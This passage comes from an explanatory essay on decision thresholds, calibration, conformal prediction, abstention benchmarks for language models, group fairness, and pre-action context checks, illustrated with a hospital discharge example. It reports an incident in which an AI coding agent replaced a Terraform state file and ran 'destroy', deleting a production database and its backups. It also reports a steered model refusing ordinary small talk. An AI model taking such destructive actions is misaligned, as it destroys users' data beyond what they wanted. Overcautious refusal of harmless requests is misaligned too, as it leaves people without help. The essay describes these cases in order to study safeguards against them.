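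The proof depends on the other signals being able to reach the threshold θ. Suppose there are five yes-or-no conditions, each with a weight of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.7, any four are enough, so the platform can disable the account without checking the context. With a threshold of 1, four conditions reach only 0.8, so the score permits an action exactly when all five hold, just as a list would. In general, a condition is required whenever all the other weights add up to less than the threshold. If such a score counts as a list, Lavi's claim about weights is true by definition.

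The result therefore reflects how people usually set thresholds. They balance misses against false alarms, which normally puts the threshold well below the sum of the weights. They also include signals such as a model's confidence, which almost never reaches exactly 1, so a threshold equal to the sum would block nearly everything.

In emergency medicine, for example, the HEART score gives a patient 0 to 2 points for each of five things: history, heart tracing, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. A total of 3 or less counts as low risk. A patient with a very high troponin level and nothing else wrong scores 2, and so counts as low risk despite the alarming result. To classify a patient as low risk, the HEART pathway also requires two normal troponin tests. Samuels and colleagues give a risk of 0.8% to 1.7% for patients with a low score and 0.4% for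 those the pathway classes as low risk. These figures come from different studies, and a second test also provides new information, so the requirement may explain only part of the difference.

Lavi's practical advice is good even though the theorem proves less than it seems to. A doctor or an auditor can read a separate list of conditions, whereas a condition stored only in the weights may stop being required the next time an engineer retrains the model. The list should stay short, because each item adds cost. If a tracing costs a tenth of a review, the 500 extra tracings a year that H1′ could require would cost 50 units a year. They would be worth that if they prevented one miss every two years.

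Required conditions don't remove the need for thresholds, either. Lavi's rule for the account requires "sufficient contextual verification", and somebody has to decide how much is sufficient. One message to the user might be enough before a one-day suspension but not before a permanent ban. Whoever decides must again weigh the effort of checking against the harm of a mistake, and Lavi doesn't settle which conditions to require or how to calibrate them. H1′ mostly avoids this problem because whether a doctor has read the tracing is a yes-or-no question.

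### When nobody can estimate the risk

The hospital can estimate its risks because it sees 10,000 similar patients a year and later learns what happened to many of them. Governments often lack comparable data for new kinds of AI. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026), an article on the OECD's AI website that gives its authors' own views, distinguishes risk from uncertainty. People face risk when they can estimate both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and uncertainty when they can't reliably estimate at least one of the two. For example, they may know that AI can help with certain cyberattacks but not how many more attacks there will be.

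In such cases, there is no trustworthy number to put into "risk × cost". Régis and colleagues discuss a guide for policymakers that recommends making society less vulnerable, limiting how far harm can spread, and keeping the ability to change course as knowledge improves. They also point out that waiting for conclusive evidence is a choice with its own dangers.

The hospital would face a small version of this problem if a new virus produced symptoms the software had never seen. If doctors could say only that a patient's risk was between 0.2% and 3%, they couldn't tell whether it was above the 1% threshold. But the hospital could switch the software off for patients with those symptoms, or have a nurse phone everyone the morning after it sent them home. The calls would make more mistakes reversible, whether the true risk was 0.2% or 3%. The hospital would still need at least a rough guess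 at the harm nurses might prevent to decide how many to pay for.

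## Measuring how uncertain the system is

The 1% threshold works only if the software's risk estimates are right on average. A single patient either has a serious illness or doesn't, so nobody can check the estimate for one patient alone. But the hospital can test the software's calibration by comparing its estimates with what happened across many patients. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain.

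Suppose the software gives each of 1,000 patients a 0.5% risk of serious illness, and missing one seriously ill patient is as bad as doing 100 reviews. If the software is well calibrated, 5 of the patients are seriously ill, and sending everyone home does as much harm as 500 reviews, half the harm of reviewing them all. But if 20 are seriously ill, the real risk is 2%, and sending everyone home does as much harm as 2,000 reviews. That is twice the harm of reviewing them all, even though the software followed the 1% rule.

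The hospital can test calibration by grouping patients with similar estimates and counting how many turned out to be ill. This takes a lot of patients when the illness is rare. Among 1,000 patients with a true risk of 0.5%, there will usually be between 1 and 10 cases, so a count of 8 would be only weak evidence that an estimate of 0.5% was too low, while a count of 20 would be strong evidence. The hospital also has to find out what happened to the people it sent home, some of whom will have gone to another hospital.

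Good calibration alone does not make software useful. A program that gave every patient the hospital's average risk of 2% would be perfectly calibrated, but under the 1% rule it would send everyone for review.

### Trading coverage for selective risk

To be useful, the software must also rank ill patients above healthy ones. The hospital can then reduce coverage (the share of cases the software decides) to lower selective risk (the error rate among those cases). The table extends the hospital's illustrative figures to four thresholds.

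| Advise "home" below | Patients advised to go home | Coverage | Misses | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3,000 | 30% | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 7,000 | 70% | 21 | 0.3% |
| 6% | 9,000 | 90% | 81 | 0.9% |
| No threshold | 10,000 | 100% | 200 | 2% |

Raising coverage from 30% to 70% saves 4,000 reviews and adds 18 misses, which is worthwhile if one miss is as bad as 100 reviews. By the same measure, raising it from 70% to 90% is not worthwhile, because it saves only 2,000 more reviews and adds 60 more misses.

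The trade-off depends only on how well the software ranks patients. If every estimate were six times too low, the ranking would be the same, but the software would estimate a patient's risk at 1% when it was really 6%. The hospital would expect the results in the second row of the table but get those in the third, with 81 misses a year. Better software improves the ranking, but the estimates must also be calibrated for the hospital to get the results it chose.

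### Recalibrating the scores

Engineers can often correct poor calibration without retraining the model. They need a set of patients whose outcomes are known and who were not in the training data. They compare the model's estimates with the outcomes, fit a correction, and check the corrected estimates on another set of patients.

One common correction is temperature scaling. It first converts a probability p into a score z that can take any value:

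z = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

It then divides z by a number T, the temperature, and converts the result back into a probability. The engineers choose the T that fits the outcomes best. For an estimate of 0.5%, z is −5.29. Dividing by T = 1.36 gives −3.89, which corresponds to a risk of 2%. The same correction turns 0.1% into about 0.6%, so only patients with an original estimate below about 0.19% would still get the advice "can go home".

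A single number can't correct every pattern of errors. If the software underestimates only the lowest risks, the engineers could use isotonic regression. This method replaces the estimates in each range with the rate of illness observed there, and never gives a higher-ranked patient a lower risk than a lower-ranked one. It is more flexible but needs more data, because a single case can noticeably change the rate in a range. In a range of 400 patients, a third case would raise the rate from 0.5% to 0.75%.

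Any correction also goes out of date. If a new clinic nearby starts treating people with minor complaints, the patients who still come to the emergency department will be sicker on average, and the software may underestimate their risk until someone recalibrates it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives a set of possible answers with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. It works with any model, even a badly calibrated one. The procedure has four steps:

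1. Collect n past cases with known answers that the supplier did not use for training.
2. Give each case a "strangeness" score, for example 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This is the cutoff.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose strangeness is no higher than the cutoff.

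Suppose a model estimates whether chest pain comes from the heart, the lungs or the stomach. Nine past patients have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. With an error rate of 20%, the cutoff is the eighth score (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 0.70. The model gives a new patient probabilities of 60% for the stomach, 35% for the heart and 5% for the lungs. Subtracting each probability from 1 gives scores of 0.40, 0.65 and 0.95. Only the first two are within the cutoff, so the set is "stomach or heart". The system could then defer the case, because the set contains more than one answer.

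The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 80% of the time, provided that the new patient comes from the same population as the past ones. This is because the new patient's score is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all ten scores. Statisticians call this probability "coverage" too, but it differs from the share of cases a system decides.

The 80% is an average over all patients, so it can mislead. It does not limit selective risk. If 600 of 1,000 patients get a single answer and 400 get two, all of the 200 permitted errors could fall among the 600, and a system that acted only on single answers would be wrong a third of the time. An average can also hide poor results for one group. If the sets are right for 800 of 1,000 patients aged over 80 and for 8,700 of 9,000 younger ones, the overall figure is 95%, but the figure for the older group is 80%.

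The worst case for the hospital is the group of patients who are ill. A program that put everyone in the set "not seriously ill" would meet a 95% guarantee and miss all of them. The usual fix is to run the procedure separately on ill patients. With records of 99 past patients who were ill and an error rate of 1%, the program advises "home" only if the new patient's estimated risk is lower than that of all 99. A new ill patient is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance of having the lowest estimate and being sent home by mistake is 1%. On average, the hospital would miss no more than 2 of its 200 ill patients a year.

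This reduces coverage. If one of the 99 had an estimate of 0.05%, hardly anyone could go home. A separate 1% guarantee for ill patients over 80 would require data from 99 such patients, which would take about five years to collect at a hospital that sees 20 a year. The population may have changed by then, in which case the guarantee no longer holds, and the procedure does not detect such a change.

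### Getting a confidence estimate from a language model

Discharge software built on a language model must produce a numerical measure of its uncertainty before anyone can recalibrate that measure or compare it with a threshold. There are three main ways to get one.

The simplest method is to ask the system how confident it is. Lin, Hilton and Evans trained the language model GPT-3 to state its confidence (*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, 2022), and its statements were fairly well calibrated even on some types of question it had not been trained on. But *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several later studies in which stated confidence performed poorly or did not carry over to new tasks. A supplier should treat "90% confident" as a raw score and check it against outcomes, as it would any other score.

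Another way to measure uncertainty is to ask the system the same question more than once and see if the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. Their scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro's coverage (the share of questions it answered) fell from about 99% to 70%, and its selective risk (the share of those answers that were wrong) fell from about 28% to 13%. Claude Opus 4.5 gained less, with coverage falling from about 67% to 54% and selective risk from about 45% to 37%.

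Checking whether a model's answers agree detects its random errors, but a model that has learned something false will probably repeat it. If the discharge software misses "a tight band around the ribs" both times it reads the notes, its two answers will agree and the patient will go home.

The third source is the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, this activity can indicate that a question is unanswerable even when the model answers it. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pattern in this activity that goes with abstaining. When the researchers strengthened the pattern, the models abstained on 88% to 98% of questions that were subjective, ambiguous or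 about fast-changing facts, compared with 0% to 44% before. Weakening it reduced abstention to 8% or less.

Strengthening the pattern also made models abstain from small talk in 64% to 90% of cases. When greeted with "Hey man, what's up?", one model replied that there was no prior conversation or context. The pattern seems to control how willing a model is to answer anything, so a supplier could use it to make a model abstain more often, but not necessarily in the right cases. A supplier that rents a model over the internet usually can't see this activity.

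### Why scoring rewards a guess

Models answer even when they are uncertain, though they may have some internal sign of that uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes these answers to two stages of development.

The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large amount of text. A model can learn grammar well because grammar follows patterns, but it has little basis for predicting a stranger's birthday that it has seen only once or never. The paper derives a lower limit on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to invent at least about 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors.

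Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" when unsure, but developers judge their models largely by tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such tests, a model that always said "I don't know" when unsure would rank below an otherwise identical model that guessed. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit at best.

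Their remedy is to state a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses 3 points and "I don't know" scores 0, a model with a probability p of being right can expect this score for answering:

p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3

That is where the 75% threshold for a penalty of 3 comes from. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Probability of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
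|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Kalai and colleagues want test makers to add these penalties to the tests that developers already compete on. Separate tests for false answers exist, but a developer can ignore a bad result on one if its model leads the main rankings.

The argument about incentives is correct but incomplete, and the 2026 experiment supports it. The agreement check lowered all four models' accuracy under ordinary scoring, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. When the question stated how abstentions would be scored, the check raised every model's score. It is less clear how much of the problem comes from public tests, since companies rarely disclose the scoring they use in their own training.

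Wang and colleagues found that stated penalties also have too little effect. The four models in the 2026 experiment abstained more often as the stakes rose, but without the agreement check all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had never answered. Developers may have to train models on stated stakes, as *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) does with prompts that offer between 0.2 and 0.8 points for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that in ordinary use, people rarely tell a model how serious a mistake would be.

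### Do current models know when to abstain?

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench to test models on questions that nobody could properly answer as asked. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram but the dog's weight isn't given. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Besides missing information, the questions involve unknown answers, false assumptions, outdated facts, personal opinions and unclear intentions. A response counts as an abstention if it avoids a definite answer, for instance by asking for clarification. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

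The researchers tested 20 models. Results ranged from nearly perfect abstention on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost none on MediQ, a medical dataset. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning were 24% worse at abstaining, on average, than the models they came from. Both reasoning models often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing facts. A prompt that described when to abstain improved abstention.

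Those models are now old, and newer ones know much more. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. When it launched in November 2025, the best of 40 models scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and gave a wrong answer to 81% of the rest. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% right and scores 67. The two versions are not directly comparable, but the new one omits questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger than the scores suggest.

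Most of this improvement seems to come from getting more answers right. Judging by its figures, Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right, so a current model can be very cautious. But LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, scores 8% on the same measure, and a model can score that low by declining almost every question.

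Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, separated caution from judgement. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research, each in two versions. One version included the right answer among the options, and the other replaced it with a wrong answer. Both let the model abstain. A model that knew the answer should choose it in the first version and abstain in the second.

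| Model | Abstained when the right answer was there | Abstained when it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

When the right answer was removed, the eight models abstained only 5 percentage points more often on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two of them, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models differ far more in how often they abstain overall than in how much removing the right answer changes that rate.

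Astra's caution had some value. The published scores imply that when the right answer was among the options, Astra answered 37% of the questions and got about 92% of those right. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol answered nearly everything and was right about 58% of the time. When every option was wrong, Astra still picked one in 26% of cases. The test is small. Language models wrote and checked the questions without review by Arctic scientists, so some of the answers marked as right may be wrong.

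Tests with images have found similar problems. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) paired 6,069 images with instructions for a robot. Six models abstained in 41.3% of cases when the object in the instruction was missing, but in only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to more than one object. Within the GPT 5.4 family, larger models did little better. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a strongly worded instruction to abstain raised GPT-5's success on one set of unanswerable questions from 4.9% to 37.2%. Adding a second model to verify answers raised success on unanswerable questions to 75–92% in systems built on Claude, but those systems then got only 36–40% of the answerable questions right.

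The hospital's supplier should therefore not rely on a language model to notice that a blood test is missing. Ordinary code can check the record for the result.

### Calibration across groups

Software that is well calibrated for the hospital's patients as a whole can still be badly calibrated for some of them. Suppose it gives 2,000 patients a risk of 0.9%, and 18 of them turn out to be ill, as it predicted. But 15 of the 18 are among the 1,000 patients over 75, and only 3 are among the 1,000 younger patients. The older patients' real risk is 1.5%, so they should have had a review under the hospital's threshold. The software sent them home because the healthier younger patients brought down the average.

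This is unfair because the hospital promised everyone the same threshold, and older patients in effect got a laxer one. To find such errors, the hospital has to check calibration separately for each group it is worried about, and small groups again take years to produce enough cases.

Good calibration in each group still doesn't make all the error rates equal. Suppose the software now gives only two estimates, 0.5% and 10%, and both are correct for old and young alike.

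| | 2,000 older patients | 2,000 younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of 10%, so reviewed | 1,200, of whom 120 are ill | 200, of whom 20 are ill |
| Estimate of 0.5%, so sent home | 800, of whom 4 are ill | 1,800, of whom 9 are ill |
| Share of ill patients missed | 4 of 124 (3%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| Share of healthy patients reviewed | 1,080 of 1,876 (58%) | 180 of 1,971 (9%) |

People could rightly complain that the software misses nearly a third of ill younger patients, and that it keeps most healthy older patients waiting. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that the conflict is general. If a score is calibrated in two groups, the groups can't have both the same average score among ill people and the same average score among healthy people, unless they have equal rates of illness or the predictions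 are perfect.

The hospital therefore has to choose, and calibration within each group seems the better minimum requirement. Without it, the 1% threshold would correspond to different actual risks for different groups. Equalising the misses would require reviewing many younger patients at a risk of 0.5% or sending home older patients at 10%. The 31% is still useful because it suggests that the software doesn't recognise serious illness in young people very well, and a better test for them would reduce misses without making anyone else worse off.

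### Telling people how uncertain the system is

Even a perfectly calibrated 0.7% is useful only if the doctor understands it. In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 physicians to work out how likely a disease was after a positive test. The physicians were right 10% of the time when the problems used percentages and 46% of the time when the same problems used counts of people. The software could display "about 7 in 1,000 patients like this one have a serious illness" instead of 0.7%.

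Expressing uncertainty in words can also help, but the phrasing matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The participants were not doctors. The benefit also depends on the system expressing doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong, because staff who saw a warning for every patient would soon ignore the warnings.

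Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, propose to replace numbers with three labels, each tied to an action and a short explanation:

| Uncertainty | Principle | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| High | Precaution | Warns the user and recommends an expert |
| Medium | Deference | Gives a partial answer and points to a source to check |
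| Low | Responsibility | Gives a full answer with a disclaimer |

They argue that people misread probabilities and that anyone can inspect or change a handful of written rules. Both points are reasonable. Their approach also ties uncertainty to an action, which the OECD and UNESCO principles fail to do. But their method for choosing a label is weak. The version they tested looks for words such as "might" in the model's answer. On 20 invented medical and legal questions, it chose the right label half the time. Since 8 of the 20 questions were "medium", a program that always chose "medium" would have been right 40% of the time.

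The system also gave its strongest warning in 25% of the cases about men and in none of those about women. Removing age and sex from the questions closed this gap, but only because the system then stopped giving that warning in cases about men. The test used too few questions for either result to be reliable. Nobody tested whether users understood the explanations, which scored as fairly difficult to read. The paper's legal argument is also unreliable, because it quotes Article 9 of the EU's AI Act as requiring alerts about "significant uncertainty", a phrase that does not appear in the article.

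The hospital could keep the written rules and replace the search for hedging words with a calibrated risk estimate. "Low" might mean below 0.5%, "medium" from 0.5% to 1%, and "high" above 1%. The patient at 0.7% would then get the advice "can go home", with a note to the doctor about what to check before signing.

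## Checking the facts of the case before acting

Even well-calibrated software can mislead a doctor if it works from the wrong facts. The software might put a patient's risk at 0.7% because it used last night's blood pressure, or because someone filed another person's blood test in the record. A context check looks for such problems when the decision is being made. The hospital could base the check on five questions and show the advice "can go home" only if the answer to all of them is yes.

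| Question | What the hospital's program looks up | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Are the needed facts present? | Vital signs, blood tests, list of medicines | Request the missing item |
| Is the case of a kind the system was built for? | Age, pregnancy, similarity to past patients | Defer to a doctor |
| Are the facts still current? | Time of each reading, and anything added since the estimate | Measure or estimate again |
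| Is the instruction clear? | Whether an order could mean two different things right now | Ask the person who wrote it |
| Does whoever approved the action have the authority? | The approver's role and the limits of that role | Send the case to someone who has it |

These are required conditions, like H1′, so a low risk estimate can't make up for a "no".

### Are the needed facts present?

The hospital lists the facts each action requires, and a program checks the record for them. The program has to distinguish a blank from a zero and from a "no".

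The check cannot catch a missing value if another program has already filled it in. Developers often replace missing values with an average, because many statistical models cannot run with gaps. If the hospital's data feed did this for troponin, a patient whom nobody had tested could appear to have a normal result, and the check would pass. The feed should therefore mark every value it has filled in.

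Two governments filled gaps in the facts in a similar way when they investigated people on benefits. From October 2013 to August 2015, the US state of Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked. When an employer's wage records didn't match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, the rules required a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that the error was unintentional. MiDAS could not assess intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

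The penalties were two to four times the overpayment. The state demanded that Patti Jo Cahoo repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. A claimant's failure to answer the questionnaire is weak evidence of fraud because it has so many other explanations. Cahoo said she had never seen the questionnaire, though she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, said hers went to an address where she no longer lived.

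Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had passed to an investigator, according to the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to, but without the intent that would have made it fraud.

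The investigators' figure may be lower because they caught some mistakes or because they received different kinds of cases, but 44% is still a high rate of reversal. Staff who decided cases used the same decision rules as the computer, so their involvement did not necessarily supply the missing facts. The agency gave reasons for these reversals in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), when it was about halfway through the investigators' cases. In 72% of the reversals, it had averaged someone's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first 5 weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 8. Averaging gives her $500 for every week, so she appears to have worked throughout her claim.

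The state switched off the automatic decisions in August 2015. Trained staff now decide every fraud case and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) reported that a state court had approved a $20 million settlement.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, made the same error with annual incomes. It divided the income on a person's tax record by 26 and compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. People who couldn't disprove the difference received a bill. In 2023, a public inquiry called a Royal Commission found that the results were often inaccurate and that the method did not comply with social security law. The inquiry also found that a government department had advised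 against averaging on legal grounds before ministers approved the scheme, and that the proposal ministers saw didn't mention averaging, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

A better program would not have been enough in Australia's Robodebt scheme, because officials went ahead despite being warned. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that staff consider each person's circumstances before starting to recover a debt. The government has cancelled or refunded the debts, and in June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

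### Is the case of a kind the system was built for?

Makers of automated cars specify the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as road type, maximum speed and weather. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. The car has to keep checking them after the driver switches the system on. Under UN Regulation No. 157, the car must prompt the driver to take over for events known in advance, such as the exit where its route leaves the motorway, and also for unplanned events, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. The regulation also allows partial responses, such as slowing down when poor visibility shortens the range of the sensors.

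The hospital's supplier could write a similar list, which might say that the software is for adults who are not pregnant and have not come from another hospital. Checking a patient against the list fails when the software has no data on one of the conditions. For example, "patients who can describe their own symptoms" is a sensible limit for software that relies on reported chest pain, but a program can't enforce it unless the patient's record has a field for it.

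No list covers every strange case, so engineers also use statistical tests for unfamiliar inputs. The simplest tests flag values outside the range in the training data. A better one compares whole patients, because an age of 25 and a history of three heart attacks are each ordinary but very unusual together. For each new patient, the program finds the ten most similar patients in the training data and measures how different they are from the new one. It refers the case to a doctor if the difference is larger than it was for 99% of past patients. With this cutoff, the hospital's doctors would receive about 100 of 10,000 ordinary patients a year, as well as some of the unusual ones. If the cutoff were 95%, they would receive about 500 ordinary patients, but the program would miss fewer unusual ones.

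Such tests can fail badly because they compare cases only on what the program measures. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) found that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than pictures of animals and vehicles. In the hospital, a woman who doesn't yet know that she is pregnant would look to the test like any other patient of her age. The test can also defer a case needlessly, such as that of a healthy 104-year-old with a sprained wrist.

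The conditions that permit an action can also stop holding after it begins. A robot that checks a room only once will not notice a child who walks in later. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 randomised trials with simulated robots. When conditions changed while a robot was acting, a program that monitored it throughout reduced unsafe continuation from 100% to 22%. The program detected 61% of violations that arose during an action. The five methods it was compared with detected none, but they filter actions before they start, so this result is weak evidence about their quality.

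### Are the facts still current?

Some facts, such as a blood pressure reading, go out of date with age, and a time limit is enough to detect them. Others go out of date because new information arrives, perhaps a minute later. To detect these, a program needs a record of which facts each decision relied on.

Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, give an example from insurance. An AI agent may approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one of $4,800. Before the insurer pays, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200. If the payment software asks only whether an approval exists, it will find one and use it. The researchers' design handles the case in five steps:

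1. The program stores the approval together with everything it relied on, including the amount, the evidence, the limit and the approver's authority.
2. The new estimate arrives. Because the amount is among the stored facts, the program cancels the permission to pay.
3. The program applies the rules again to the current facts and finds that $7,200 needs senior review.
4. It holds the payment and sends the claim to a senior person.
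5. Immediately before any payment, it checks that nothing relevant has changed since the latest approval.

If the estimate later fell back to $4,800, the first approval would stay cancelled, and the program would have to decide again.

Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that a much simpler program, which compared the amount with $5,000 just before payment, would also stop this payout. The stored facts are more useful when an approval depends on something harder to compare than a number, such as an inspection report that a later inspection contradicts.

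The researchers tested the design by replaying 42 scripted cases. In 15 of these, an approval became invalid after the agent had obtained it. The program detected all 15 and held 14 of the actions. In the other case, the facts changed after the action had gone out but before it was complete, so the program could only compensate for the effect. The comparison program detected none of the 15.

This is weak evidence that the design is better than the alternatives. The researchers built the comparison program to approve once and never check again, so it could not have scored above zero. They also invented the cases and the rules, and two of the four researchers appear to work for a company whose business is controlling AI agents. The replay shows that the program works as designed, but not how often approvals become outdated at a real insurer.

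The checks also create more work for reviewers. The researchers' program sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, while the comparison program sent 5. One of those extra reviews might be very valuable, but an insurer with too few senior staff would soon have a backlog. The researchers' program also held up one of the 15 cases that had nothing wrong with them, because the amount had changed, even though it was still within the approver's limit.

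Much of this extra work depends on which changes count as relevant. In five further cases, Bhadane and colleagues added 10 to 20 irrelevant events after each approval. A program that treated every change in the record as relevant made 74 repeat decisions and cancelled five approvals unnecessarily, while one that tracked only the listed facts did neither. But with a short list, an approval will stand if the fact that undermines it isn't listed. When nobody is sure what a decision depends on, the researchers recommend a wider list or a human review.

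The hospital would need both kinds of check. Suppose the software estimates a patient's risk at 14:00, the laboratory reports a high troponin level at 14:20, and the doctor opens the advice at 14:40. The program should withdraw the advice at 14:20. It should keep the advice if a clerk only corrects the patient's postcode. If no new result arrives but the blood pressure reading passes its time limit, the program should request a new reading.

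The check can still fail because of delays elsewhere. If the laboratory phones in the result and nobody enters it until 15:00, the record will look current at 14:40 but the result will be missing.

AI agents that manage computer systems can cause serious damage when they act on outdated facts. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes moving a website one night in February 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases and keeps a list of them in a "state file". Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform behaved as if nothing existed and began to create things he already had.

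He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the folder from his old computer so that the agent could compare the two. He didn't notice that the agent then replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live system behind his online courses. The agent then ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which deleted that system, two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the system, found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours later.

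Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run such commands, and says the agent had advised him to keep the two projects separate. Two simple checks would have helped. One would have blocked Terraform from running without its state file. The other would have compared the resources to be deleted with those created that evening, and shown that the database, which held two and a half years of work, was not one of the new ones. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

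### Is the instruction clear?

Suppose a doctor types "OK to go after bloods". This could mean the patient can leave once a nurse has taken the blood, or once the results are back and normal. A program can check an instruction by listing its plausible meanings and working out what each one requires now. While the results are pending, the two meanings conflict, so the program should ask the doctor. Once the results come back normal, the patient can go home under either meaning, so asking would only waste the doctor's time.

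The check fails when the system identifies only one meaning, as language models often do. In the test that paired images with instructions for a robot, they abstained far less often when two objects fitted the instruction than when none did. The hospital can partly avoid this problem by replacing free text with a choice between "after blood is taken" and "after results are reviewed".

One approach to missing information is to make the search for it a separate step. In *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, Seck (2026) tested a design in which a language model records missing evidence as it investigates a case, and a later step decides whether a person must review the result. The test used 11 appeals against health insurers' refusals to authorise treatment. Seck reports that the design decided 10 correctly, against 6 and 5 for two simpler set-ups, but also describes two of its decisions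 as wrong. The design sent both of those to a person, while the simpler set-ups made five or six wrong decisions without flagging them for human review.

Eleven cases are too few to establish much, and Seck designed both the system and the test. A system that sent every case to a person would also make no unnoticed errors, so the result is useful only alongside the share of cases the system decided itself. Still, a separate list of missing evidence gives a doctor or an auditor something to check, which a single final answer does not.

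### Does whoever approved the action have the authority?

To check authority, a program needs a table of who may approve what, up to which limit and in which circumstances. It compares this table with the approver's identity and the facts of the case. The most common mistake is to treat access as authority. If the hospital's software lets any doctor click "accept", a click shows only that someone had a login. A newly qualified doctor may have a login but not be allowed to discharge a patient with a history of heart disease.

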